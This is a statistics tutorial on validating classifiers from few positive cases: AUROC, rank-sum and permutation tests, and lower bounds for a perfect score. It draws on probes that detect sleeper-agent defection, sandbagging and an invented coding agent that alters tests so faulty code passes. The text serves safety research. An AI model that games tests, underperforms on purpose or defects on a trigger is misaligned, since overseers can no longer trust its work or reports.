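# Validating a classifier with only a few positive cases: AUROC, bootstrap intervals and leave-one-repository-out testing

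## What AUROC counts, and an example with four positives

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy patients. In AI safety research, the cases are often a language model's recorded actions or internal states, and the class of interest is a rare behaviour such as sabotage. Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 1.0 when the classifier ranks every instance of the behaviour above every other case. Because the behaviour is rare, a test may contain only a handful of instances, sometimes as few as four. To judge how strong the evidence from a perfect AUROC is in such a test, we need to know what AUROC counts.

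### From scores to pairs

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which a case raises an alarm. Cases that show the behaviour are positives and the rest are negatives. At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

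The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out this equivalence for radiologists and connected it with a quantity that statisticians already used, the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic. To compute it, pair every positive with every negative. A pair earns 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 if the negative has the higher score. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

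$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} S(p_i, q_j), \qquad S(p,q)=\begin{cases}1 & p>q\\ \tfrac12 & p=q\\ 0 & p<q\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ are the scores of the $n_+$ positives and $q_j$ those of the $n_-$ negatives. The double sum on its own is the Mann-Whitney statistic.

As the threshold moves down from the highest score, the curve steps up by $1/n_+$ for each positive it passes and right by $1/n_-$ for each negative. Each step to the right adds a column to the area, and the column's height is the share of positives already passed, which are the ones that score higher than that negative. Adding up the columns therefore gives the share of correctly ordered pairs, which is why the area and the pair count agree. When a positive and a negative tie, the threshold passes both at once, the curve moves diagonally, and the pair contributes half.

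The treatment of ties matters when scores take only a few values. Hanley and McNeil analyzed 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, that one reader had rated on a five-point scale. Of the 2,958 pairs, 2,487 were in the right order, 161 were in the wrong order, and 310 were tied. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.841 if ties count as zero. Monitors built from language models can also produce ties, since they often return a whole number between 0 and 100.

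AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. A classifier that gives every case the same score gets 0.5, which is also the average for random scores, and a classifier that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. The value measured in a sample estimates the true AUROC, which is the classifier's AUROC over the whole population of cases.

### Twelve repositories, 120 runs, four positives

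Suppose an AI coding agent works in 12 code repositories, each holding the files of one software project, and makes 10 runs in each. Four of the 120 runs are positives, meaning that the agent shows the behaviour a classifier should detect, such as altering tests so that faulty code passes. The other 116 are negatives. The classifier scores every positive above every negative, so it separates the two groups perfectly and its measured AUROC is 1.0. The example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

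Four positives and 116 negatives form 464 pairs, so AUROC can move in steps of about 0.002. The steps are small, but the pairs are not independent, as Hanley and McNeil noted of such comparisons generally. Each positive belongs to 116 pairs, and if its score drops, many of those pairs can become misordered at once.

| Position of the positives | Correct pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All four above every negative | 464 | 1.000 |
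| Three on top, one just below the highest negative | 463 | 0.998 |
| Three on top, one in the middle of the negatives | 406 | 0.875 |
| Three on top, one below every negative | 348 | 0.750 |

Each positive run therefore accounts for a quarter of the AUROC. If the agent had misbehaved in a fifth run that the classifier could not tell from ordinary work, the AUROC would on average have been about 0.9 instead of 1.0. If that run had ranked below every negative, the AUROC would have been about 0.8. Rounding can also hide small errors. With two positive-negative pairs out of order, the AUROC is 0.996, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimals.

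Performance at a single threshold is measured more coarsely than AUROC. With four positives, the true-positive rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The false-positive rate moves in steps of 1/116, or 0.9%, so the sample is too small to distinguish a classifier with one false alarm per thousand runs from one with none. That difference may determine whether a monitor that reads a very large number of runs is usable.

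The example has two versions. In the spread case, four repositories contain one positive and nine negatives each, and the other eight contain only negatives. In the single-repository case, one repository contains all four positives and six negatives, and the other eleven contain only negatives. The AUROC formula does not take repositories into account, so perfect separation gives 1.0 in both cases. Of the 464 positive-negative pairs, only 36 in the spread case and 24 in the single-repository case come from the same repository. The rest pair runs from different projects, so a classifier could rank many of them correctly by recognising the project.

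### Probes, folds and cross-validation

Many of the classifiers in this literature are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers a language model computes while producing an output. The most common type is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the residual stream is a long list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and ranks the cases by the sum. Because the list usually has thousands of entries, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 120 training runs, even if someone assigned the labels at random. A perfect AUROC on its training runs is therefore no evidence that a probe works.

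Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, but never tests a classifier on a case it trained on. In five-fold cross-validation of the constructed example, a researcher splits the 120 runs into five groups of 24. In each fold, the researcher sets a different group aside, trains a new classifier on the other 96 runs and scores the 24 held-out runs. After five folds, every run has a score. With so few positives, the results can depend on how the runs are split. If the researcher assigns runs to groups at random, the four positives land in four different groups only about one time in five. When two share a group, the classifier for that fold has only two positives to train on. The researcher can force an even spread, but at least one group will still have no positive and therefore no AUROC of its own. Random assignment also puts runs from the same repository in both the training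 and test sets, so researchers sometimes hold out whole repositories instead.

### Few positives in training, few in testing

"Only four positives" may refer to the cases used to train the classifier or to those used to test it. Having few positives to train on makes a good classifier harder to build, but a large test can still establish how good the result is. If the test has few positives, the classifier's quality remains uncertain no matter how much data went into training. Cross-validating the 120 runs uses the same four positives for both training and testing. If a researcher uses the runs only to test a probe trained elsewhere, the shortage affects testing alone.

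Published probes vary greatly in how much training data they use. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on up to about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained statements the model had reason to believe were false. Performance improved as they added data. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a test of 700 episodes across 14 scenarios in which some agents secretly pursue a harmful side task.

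At the other extreme is a well-known result from 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, studied models that the company had deliberately trained to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They called the harmful response "defection". To build a detector, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the final token in a middle layer. Subtracting the second list of numbers from the first gave a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the general recipe, which is a difference of two means:

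$$u = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{+}$ is the average activation, at the chosen layer, over the training texts with the dangerous answer, and $\bar{a}_{-}$ is the average over those with the harmless one. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto $u$. In this case there was one positive and one negative training text, so each average covers a single text. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or the year.

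The test behind such figures was much larger. In a later comment, MacDiarmid, writing as Monte M, gave true-positive rates of 0.255591, 0.894569 and 0.968051 at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the detector in the post's headline plot, which came from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". Those decimals match 80, 280 and 303 divided by 313, so the test almost certainly contained 313 prompts that trigger defection, or a multiple of 313. Ranking one of those prompts last would have lowered the AUROC by about 0.003 at most, compared with 0.25 in the constructed example. The rates also show that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most positives when false alarms must be rare, since this one missed about three quarters of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

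A large test establishes how well a probe works on the model and kind of prompt tested, but not whether it will work as well on others. Anthropic's own checks gave grounds for caution. The method found nothing in the base model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Defection evidently changed the activations so strongly that many directions could detect it. The researchers suggested that this strong effect might be an artefact of how they had implanted the behaviour.

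Later results are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the detector from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on other implanted behaviours in six open models, using 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each behaviour. Mean AUROC per model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672. On a trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests, the detector scored 0.849 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.309 in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the single-pair probe could tell true answers from falsehoods that Llama 3.3 70B produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther. It scored 0.549, and 0.325 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues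 did not design the probe for this task, so its failure is evidence about how general the method is and does not count against their original measurement.

Probes with a larger training set have a mixed record too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team used probes trained on simple honest and dishonest texts to search for models that deliberately underperform. Scores were clearly elevated on one such model, Cedar. On another, Oak, they were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had received the password that restored its abilities. Together with the results of Hollinsworth and colleagues, this suggests that probes can detect misbehaviour well in some settings, but that a near-perfect AUROC in one setting is a poor guide to performance in another.

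### What could produce the perfect score

The constructed example has only four positives, so its AUROC of 1.0 is less certain than Anthropic's result, which used 313 test positives. The classifier may be strong, with a true AUROC close to 1. It could equally be a moderate classifier, with a true AUROC well below 1, if the four positives happened to be easy ones. A researcher who tries many layers, prompts or directions on the same 120 runs and keeps the best will sometimes choose a classifier that scored well by chance. Similarly, the best of Anthropic's random directions looked far better than a typical one.

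The ranking might also be repeatable but have little to do with the behaviour. This can happen when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but isn't what the classifier should detect, such as the coding style of the one repository where all the positives occurred. Leakage, where information about held-out runs reaches the classifier during training or selection, can also inflate the score. Collecting more positives guards against a lucky sample, but the shortcut would work as well on forty positives from that one repository as on four.

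## How often chance alone gives a perfect AUROC

Luck is the simplest explanation for a perfect AUROC from four positives, and the probability of getting one by chance can often be calculated exactly. In the constructed example of 120 runs, luck is a very unlikely explanation if the researcher fixed a single score in advance. It becomes much more plausible if the researcher picked the score from many candidates, or if runs from the same repository resemble each other.

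### One score, fixed in advance

Suppose that a score has nothing to do with the label, and sort the runs from the highest score to the lowest. The four positives are then equally likely to occupy any set of four places in the order. Only one set, the top four places, gives an AUROC of 1.0. The chance of perfect separation is therefore 1 divided by the number of ways to choose the positives from all the cases:

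$$P(\text{AUROC}=1)=\frac{1}{\binom{n_+ + n_-}{n_+}}=\frac{n_+!\;n_-!}{(n_+ + n_-)!}$$

Going down the order one run at a time gives the same answer. In the constructed example, the top run is a positive with probability 4/120. If it is, three positives remain among 119 runs, so the second is also a positive with probability 3/119. The next two factors are 2/118 and 1/117, and the product of all four is 1 in 8,214,570. Perfect separation by chance is much more likely with fewer negatives. With four positives, it happens 1 time in 10,626 with 20 negatives, 1 in 1,001 with ten, and 1 in 70 with four.

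This is the logic of the rank-sum test. According to *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012), at least six researchers or teams invented the test independently in the 1940s and early 1950s. The paper illustrates it with the ages of five men and five women in a graduate seminar. The woman is older in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so using age to predict sex gives an AUROC of 0.72. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten ages to the men, and 39 of them give the men a rank sum at least as low as the real one. Chance alone would therefore produce an AUROC of 0.72 or higher about 15% of the time, and a perfect AUROC, with every woman older than every man, once in 252.

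The probability of an imperfect AUROC is harder to calculate, because several arrangements can give the same value. *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (Mann and Whitney, 1947) gives a recurrence relation for the probability of each possible value. In the constructed example, four arrangements give an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 at two decimals, and 1,123 give at least 0.95. A score unrelated to the labels would therefore reach at least 0.95 about once in 7,300 tries.

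If a researcher chose one score before seeing the labels, and it separated four positives from 116 negatives, pure noise is thus an implausible explanation. The result doesn't rule out a mediocre classifier, which has some real relation to the label and will separate four positives perfectly far more often than noise will. The calculation also assumes that every set of four runs among the 120 was equally likely to be the positives, which is doubtful when all four come from one repository.

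### Picking the best of many candidates

Many researchers look for a behaviour with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Fomin (2026) used a published autoencoder with 131,072 features in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of classifiers for malicious prompts. If none of these features were related to the label, each would still have the chance of perfect separation given above, so the expected number of perfect features would be 131,072 times that chance.

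| Negatives, with 4 positives | Chance for one feature | Expected perfect features | Expected if either sign counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 70 | 1,872 | 3,745 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,001 | 131 | 262 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,626 | 12 | 25 |
| 116 | 1 in 8,214,570 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

The last column applies if the researcher would also accept a feature that is lower on every positive than on any negative. The expected numbers hold even if the features are correlated with each other, although correlated features tend to succeed or fail together. With ten negatives, finding a perfect feature is no evidence that it is informative, since a search through pure noise would find about 131. With 116 negatives, the probability of finding even one by chance is at most 1.6%, or 3.2% if either direction counts.

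*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the same point about interpretability research in general, noting that among thousands of candidate features, many will appear to correlate with any target by chance.

The table assumes that no two runs have the same score, which is rarely true of sparse features. A feature that is active on fewer than four runs can't separate the groups perfectly, because at least one positive ties with the negatives at zero. If it is active on three positives and nothing else, its AUROC is 0.875. Ties can only reduce the numbers in the table, sometimes by a lot. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that fold and design proteins. On average, about 80 of the 12,288 features in each autoencoder were active at a time. At that rate, if features were read at one token in each of 120 runs, the average feature would be active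 in fewer than one run. Averaging each feature over all the tokens in a run removes many of the ties and brings the expected numbers back towards those in the table. Also counting features that are lower on every positive adds little when features are sparse, because such a feature must be active on all 116 negatives.

Yu and Olson also show how to account for testing many features. They computed an AUROC for each of the 12,288 features on 275 hazardous proteins and 275 harmless ones of similar length, and tested each feature with the Mann-Whitney test. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. In one layer of the design model, about 340 features passed, and the best had an AUROC of 0.82. That result is far stronger evidence against chance than a perfect separation of four positives from ten negatives,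 because it is based on 550 proteins. With four positives, a lone perfect feature among 12,288 would need at least 47 negatives to pass the same correction at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test.

The number of features often understates the size of the search, because researchers also choose a layer, a token position and sometimes the wording of a prompt. In Fomin's results, accuracy on one dataset was 65% at one token position and 43% at another, but on a second dataset it was 29% at the first position and 71% at the second. No combination of layer and position was best on every dataset, so it is tempting to try several. Searching an autoencoder of this size for each of the model's 32 layers at two token positions would give about 8.4 million candidates. If ties are ignored, that is enough to expect one perfect feature by chance even with 116 negatives.

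Chance produces more successes when the criterion is looser than a perfect AUROC. One such criterion is that a feature catches every positive at a false-positive rate of 5% or less. In the constructed example, this allows up to five negatives to score above the lowest positive. The four positives can then occupy any of the top nine places, which gives 126 possible arrangements, compared with one for a perfect AUROC. Among 131,072 unrelated features without ties, about two would meet this criterion, and about 18 would have an AUROC of at least 0.95. A researcher who chooses the criterion after seeing the results is therefore much more likely to find a success than the expected count of 0.016 perfect features would imply.

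In some searches, nobody can count the candidates. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, had language models propose features of DNA and RNA sequences, and in one setting the performance of each round's features guides the next round's proposals. They recommend at least hundreds of sequences per class and hold some out for evaluation. With four positives, such a search could try a very large number of ideas before anyone looked at the result, and there would be no obvious number by which to multiply the probability that one candidate gets a perfect AUROC by chance.

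### Why a trained probe always succeeds on its own data

Training a linear probe is also a search, through the infinitely many scores that different weights would produce. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labellings such a search can fit. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof. Take $p$ cases, each described by $N$ activations. There are $2^p$ ways to divide them into positives and negatives. The number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly is

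$$C(p,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The proof adds one case at a time and requires the cases to be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. If a boundary separates a labelling of the existing cases, it also assigns a label to the new case, so each old labelling extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new case while still separating the others, since a tiny shift will then put the new case on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labellings. Therefore $C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)$, and repeating the step gives the formula.

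With 120 runs and 60 activations per run, a linear probe can separate exactly half of all possible labellings. With 80 activations, it can separate more than 99.9%, and with 120 or more it can separate every one. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Fomin's main experiments, has 4,096 activations at each layer. Requiring a score of 1 for each positive and 0 for each negative therefore gives 120 equations in 4,096 unknown weights. These have a solution for any choice of labels as long as the runs' activations are linearly independent. They would have no solution if, for example, two runs had identical activations but different labels.

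Since a probe can fit any labels on its training runs, only held-out scores are evidence that it works. If a researcher trains a probe on separate data and tests it once on the 120 runs, its scores don't depend on those runs' labels, so the counting formula applies and the chance of a perfect AUROC by luck is 1 in 8.2 million. In cross-validation, each run's label helps to train the probes that score other runs, so the scores depend on the labels and the formula no longer holds. Even the average AUROC under pure noise can differ from 0.5. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, a study of classifiers for eye movements, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) simulated data without any signal and found an average cross-validated AUROC of 0.39 in one design with unequal classes. Researchers therefore have to estimate the chance of a perfect cross-validated score by simulating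 the whole procedure.

### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test is such a simulation. The researcher shuffles the labels, which destroys any real relation between them and the activations, and checks how often the procedure still does as well as it did on the real labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, use it to test whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. It works as follows:

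1. Write down the full procedure that leads from activations to an AUROC, including the choice of layer, token position, features and settings. Run it on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the runs and leave the activations as they are.
3. Run the full procedure again on the shuffled labels, making every choice afresh, and record the AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Count a hit whenever the AUROC is at least as high as the real one.
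5. Compute the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the labels are unrelated to the activations:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{hits}}{1+\text{shuffles}}$$

With 999 shuffles and no hits, p is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. The added ones count the real labelling. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, and its AUROC is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Dividing hits by shuffles instead can give a p-value of zero, which would mean that chance could never produce the result. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how this can produce false positives in a large search. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has a real effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero. Those genes will pass any correction for multiple testing,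 because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero.

Step 3 is the easiest to cut short, because repeating a large search hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. Suppose a researcher has four positives and ten negatives, and finds a perfect feature among 131,072 features without ties. If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps that feature, only one of the 1,001 possible labellings gives a perfect AUROC, so p is about 0.001. If the researcher repeats the search after each shuffle, nearly every shuffle turns up a perfect feature, so p is close to 1. The second p-value is correct, because the researcher would have reported whichever feature scored highest. Rerunning the search also accounts for correlations between features or layers, because the activations stay the same. It also accounts for leakage from selecting features on all runs before cross-validation, because the same leakage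 inflates the shuffled results.

### Which labels to shuffle

Shuffling all 120 labels freely makes sense only if any run could equally well have been a positive. Mozaffari and Nadi describe a case where a similar assumption would have misled them. Programmers read two short programs and answered a comprehension question about each. A classifier that used only the extent and shape of the area their eyes covered told correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. But most of the wrong answers came from one program, and the two programs' code had different shapes on the screen. When the researchers shuffled the answers only within each program, the AUROC still averaged 0.71, so the classifier had mostly learned which program a person was reading.

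Their rule is to shuffle labels at the level at which the study assigned them, within blocks that preserve the rest of the design. A reader's native language is the same on every page, so they shuffled that label between readers and kept each reader's trials together. Pages from the same passage shared one comprehension result, so they shuffled those results between whole passages within each reader. For the answers about code, they shuffled labels between single answers within each program.

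In the constructed example, the repositories play the part of the programs. The smallest p-value a test can give is 1 divided by the number of distinct arrangements of the labels, and that depends on what the researcher shuffles:

| What the researcher shuffles | Spread case | Single-repository case |
|---|---|---|
| All labels freely | 1/8,214,570 | 1/8,214,570 |
| Labels within each repository | 1/10,000 | 1/210 |
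| Whole repositories' label patterns | 1/495 | 1/12 |

For a score fixed in advance, a perfect AUROC always has the smallest possible p-value, because no other arrangement of the labels ranks all four positives above every negative. A probe retrained on each arrangement may reach 1.0 on several of them, and its p-value will then be higher.

Free shuffling tests the null hypothesis that the scores are unrelated to the labels in any way. A classifier that only recognises repositories can violate this hypothesis and get a tiny p-value.

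Shuffling within repositories keeps the number of positives in each repository fixed. The null hypothesis is then that, within each repository, the scores are unrelated to which runs are positive. In the spread case, each of four repositories has one positive that could be any of ten runs, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 arrangements. In the single-repository case, there are 210 ways to choose four positives from ten runs. A classifier that scored this repository's runs above all others, but ranked those ten at random, would have an average AUROC of 0.974 without detecting the behaviour at all. It would reach 1.0 by chance once in 210 tries, about 39,000 times as often as pure noise. A researcher who tried just ten independent classifiers of this kind would have almost a 5% chance of finding a perfect one.

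The researcher shuffles whole patterns by moving each repository's ten labels as a block among the repositories. This tests the null hypothesis that the scores of a repository's runs are unrelated to whether it contains the behaviour. The test is appropriate if something about a repository caused the behaviour in its runs, since four positives in one repository would then amount to a single event. In the spread case, there are 495 ways to choose the four repositories with a positive. If the positive has the same run number in each of them, there are also 495 arrangements of the labels. Otherwise, moving the blocks also changes which run is the positive, and there can be up to 11,880 arrangements, although still only 495 choices of repositories. In the single-repository case, the block with the positives can go to any of 12 places, so p can't be lower than 0.083.

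Drawing more shuffles does not remove this limit. If a researcher draws 999 random shuffles within repositories in the single-repository case, about five will reproduce the real labelling, and p will be around 0.006. If the shuffles move whole patterns instead, about 83 will reproduce it. With so few arrangements, it is simpler to run each one once, which gives a p of exactly 1/210 or 1/12 for a score fixed in advance.

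A low p-value within repositories is the most relevant of these results for a claim that a probe detects the behaviour in individual runs, but it doesn't show why the scores and labels are related. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible findings even in neural networks with random, untrained weights. A permutation test would not necessarily catch this, because an untrained network's activations still depend on the text it receives, and a probe can use them to pick up differences in wording between positives and negatives. To claim that a model has learned to represent the behaviour, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy and compare the results.

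In a repository-level test, only data from more repositories can lower the smallest possible p-value. If the four positives had come from two repositories, with two in each at the same run numbers, the patterns could be arranged in 66 ways instead of 12, and that minimum would fall from 0.083 to 0.015.

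## How low the true AUROC can be when the sample shows 1.0

A classifier with a perfect measured AUROC may be mediocre, even when pure noise is an implausible explanation for the result. Researchers normally express this uncertainty with a confidence interval that extends about two standard errors either side of the measured AUROC. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured AUROC and the true one. When the measured AUROC is exactly 1.0, the usual formulas estimate it as zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

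### Why the usual standard errors vanish

For a true AUROC of $A$, $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, Hanley and McNeil give this formula:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula needs these terms because many pairs share a case. In a perfectly separated sample, the estimates of $A$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ all equal 1, so every term in the numerator is zero.

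The formula works well if the true AUROC is known to be below 1. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact when the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. With a true AUROC of 0.90, four positives and 116 negatives, the standard error is 0.104. Nearly all of this comes from the last term, roughly $(Q_2-A^2)/m$, where $m$ is the number of positives. Ten times as many negatives would reduce the standard error only to 0.103.

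Most software now uses a different estimate, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. The manual for Stata's *roctab*, a command for ROC analysis, sets out the calculation. For each positive, compute the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative, compute the share of positives that outscore it. If $S_+^2$ is the variance of the positives' shares and $S_-^2$ that of the negatives' shares, then

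$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{S_+^2}{m}+\frac{S_-^2}{n}$$

In a perfectly separated sample every share is 1. The shares don't vary, so the standard error is again zero. In the constructed example, moving a single positive is enough to make the uncertainty disappear:

| Position of the fourth positive | AUROC | DeLong standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the negatives | 0.875 | 0.126 | 0.67 |
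| Just below the highest negative | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Above every negative | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows that the problem starts before the AUROC reaches 1.0. With one run ranked slightly out of order, the lower bound is 0.99, even though there are still only four positives. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, found the same tendency in simulations. He drew 5,000 samples for each of 100 combinations of sample size, separation and spread, and compared the true variability of the AUROC with estimates from the DeLong formula, the Hanley-McNeil formula and an older one by Bamber. With continuous scores and small samples, all three tended to underestimate the standard error as the groups moved further apart.

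Hanley and McNeil warned that the distribution of measured AUROCs becomes lopsided near 1, and pointed to exact, asymmetric intervals for such cases. The R package pROC prints a warning that the interval for an AUROC of 1 is "always 1-1 and can be misleading" (Robin, Hainard and colleagues, source code, *R/ci.auc.R*). The warning also covers pROC's bootstrap interval, which is also always 1-1 in this case.

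### A confidence interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006

In October 2009, a Stata user got a 95% confidence interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006 for an AUROC of 1.0000. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, had taken Hanley and McNeil's 109 CT images and subtracted 5 from the rating of every healthy patient, so that every diseased patient was rated higher than every healthy one. The AUROC was correct, but Anderson asked a mailing list how to interpret the interval. He had seen a real dataset with a perfect AUROC, from 47 patients of whom 15 were positive, and wanted its lower limit.

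Marchenko (2009), replying for Stata's developer under the same title, confirmed that this was a bug. The two numbers match the exact binomial interval for one success in 109 trials, so the command had evidently treated an area of 1 as a count of 1. As a workaround, she suggested the interval for 109 successes in 109 trials, which has a lower limit of 0.967. The same method gives a lower limit of 0.925 for Anderson's 47 patients.

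These limits are too optimistic. The binomial calculation treats each patient as an independent trial that the classifier passed, but AUROC is a share of pairs, not patients. The calculation also doesn't depend on how many patients were positive. In the constructed example, it would give a one-sided lower bound of 0.975, the same as if 60 of the 120 runs were positives. Stata still offers this interval as an option, and the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program for medical research, marks it as recommended.

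### A lower bound without assumptions about the ROC curve

A sound lower bound needs only a short argument. Pair each of the four positives with a different negative. If the runs are independent draws from their populations, the four pairs are independent of each other, because no run appears in more than one of them. The classifier orders each pair correctly with a probability of at most $A$, the true AUROC. (If ties are possible, the probability is lower, because AUROC also gives half credit for ties.) Perfect separation requires all four pairs to be in the right order, so its probability is at most $A^4$. In general, the number of separate pairs is the size of the smaller group:

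$$P(\text{perfect separation})\le A^{\min(m,n)}$$

The lower bound is the value of the true AUROC, $A$, below which a perfect sample would occur less than 5% of the time. For four positives, it is $0.05^{1/4}=0.47$.

This result is very weak, but improving on it requires further assumptions. Suppose that a share $A$ of all positives score above every negative and the rest score below every negative. The true AUROC is then $A$, and the chance of perfect separation is exactly $A^4$, whether the sample contains 116 negatives or 116,000. A probe might behave like this if it had learned to detect one of the agent's two forms of sabotage but scored the other lower than ordinary work.

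A lower bound below 0.5 is consistent with the calculation that pure noise gives a perfect result once in 8.2 million tries, because a true AUROC of 0.5 doesn't have to mean noise. If half of the positives score above every negative and half score below, the AUROC is also 0.5, yet one time in 16 a sample of four positives will come entirely from the upper half and show an AUROC of 1.0. A researcher can therefore be nearly certain that the scores are related to the labels and still be unable to show that the true AUROC is above 0.5.

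Even in this worst case, a classifier needs a true AUROC of about 0.84 to produce a perfect sample half the time, so 0.47 is not the best guess at the true value.

Raising the lower bound takes many more positives, all ranked above every negative, and at least as many negatives as positives. A bound of 0.80 needs 14 positives, 0.90 needs 29 and 0.95 needs 59. For Anderson's 15 positives and 32 negatives, the argument gives a lower bound of 0.78 at the confidence level Marchenko used, compared with 0.925 from the workaround.

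Cortes and Mohri's *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve* discusses the largest variance the measured AUROC can have. Among all continuous score distributions with a true AUROC of $A$, this maximum is $A(1-A)/\min(m,n)$. With a true AUROC of 0.90 and four positives, the standard error could be as high as 0.15. Cortes and Mohri consider intervals from this formula often too wide to be useful in practice. The formula also gives zero at a measured AUROC of 1.0, so it doesn't correct the standard error for a perfect sample.

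### How assumptions raise the bound

The worst case requires many positives to score below every negative. Often it is more plausible that a classifier simply fails to notice some positives. Suppose that a share $d$ of positives always score above every negative, while the rest have the same distribution of scores as the negatives. An unnoticed positive wins half of its comparisons on average, so $A=(1+d)/2$. If $k$ of the $m$ sampled positives are of the unnoticed kind, they still end up above all $n$ negatives by luck with probability $1/\binom{n+k}{k}$. Summing over the possible values of $k$ gives

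$$P(\text{perfect separation})=\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,d^{\,m-k}(1-d)^k\,\frac{1}{\binom{n+k}{k}}$$

With four positives and 116 negatives, this probability falls to 5% when $d$ is 0.468, which gives a lower bound of 0.73 for the AUROC. Even with unlimited negatives, the bound would only rise to 0.74, because with 116 an unnoticed positive already rarely outranks every negative by chance.

A smooth ROC curve gives a stronger result. One simple family is $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and $t$ lies between 0 and 1. At $t=1$ the curve is the diagonal of a useless classifier, and as $t$ approaches 0 the classifier becomes perfect. The area under the curve is $A=1/(1+t)$. Hanley and McNeil's approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ come from this family.

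To find the chance of perfect separation, take the highest-scoring negative in the sample and let $v$ be the share of all negatives in the population that score above it. A random positive outscores this negative with probability $v^t$, so all $m$ positives do with probability $v^{mt}$. Since $v$ is the smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, its density is $n(1-v)^{n-1}$. Averaging over $v$ gives

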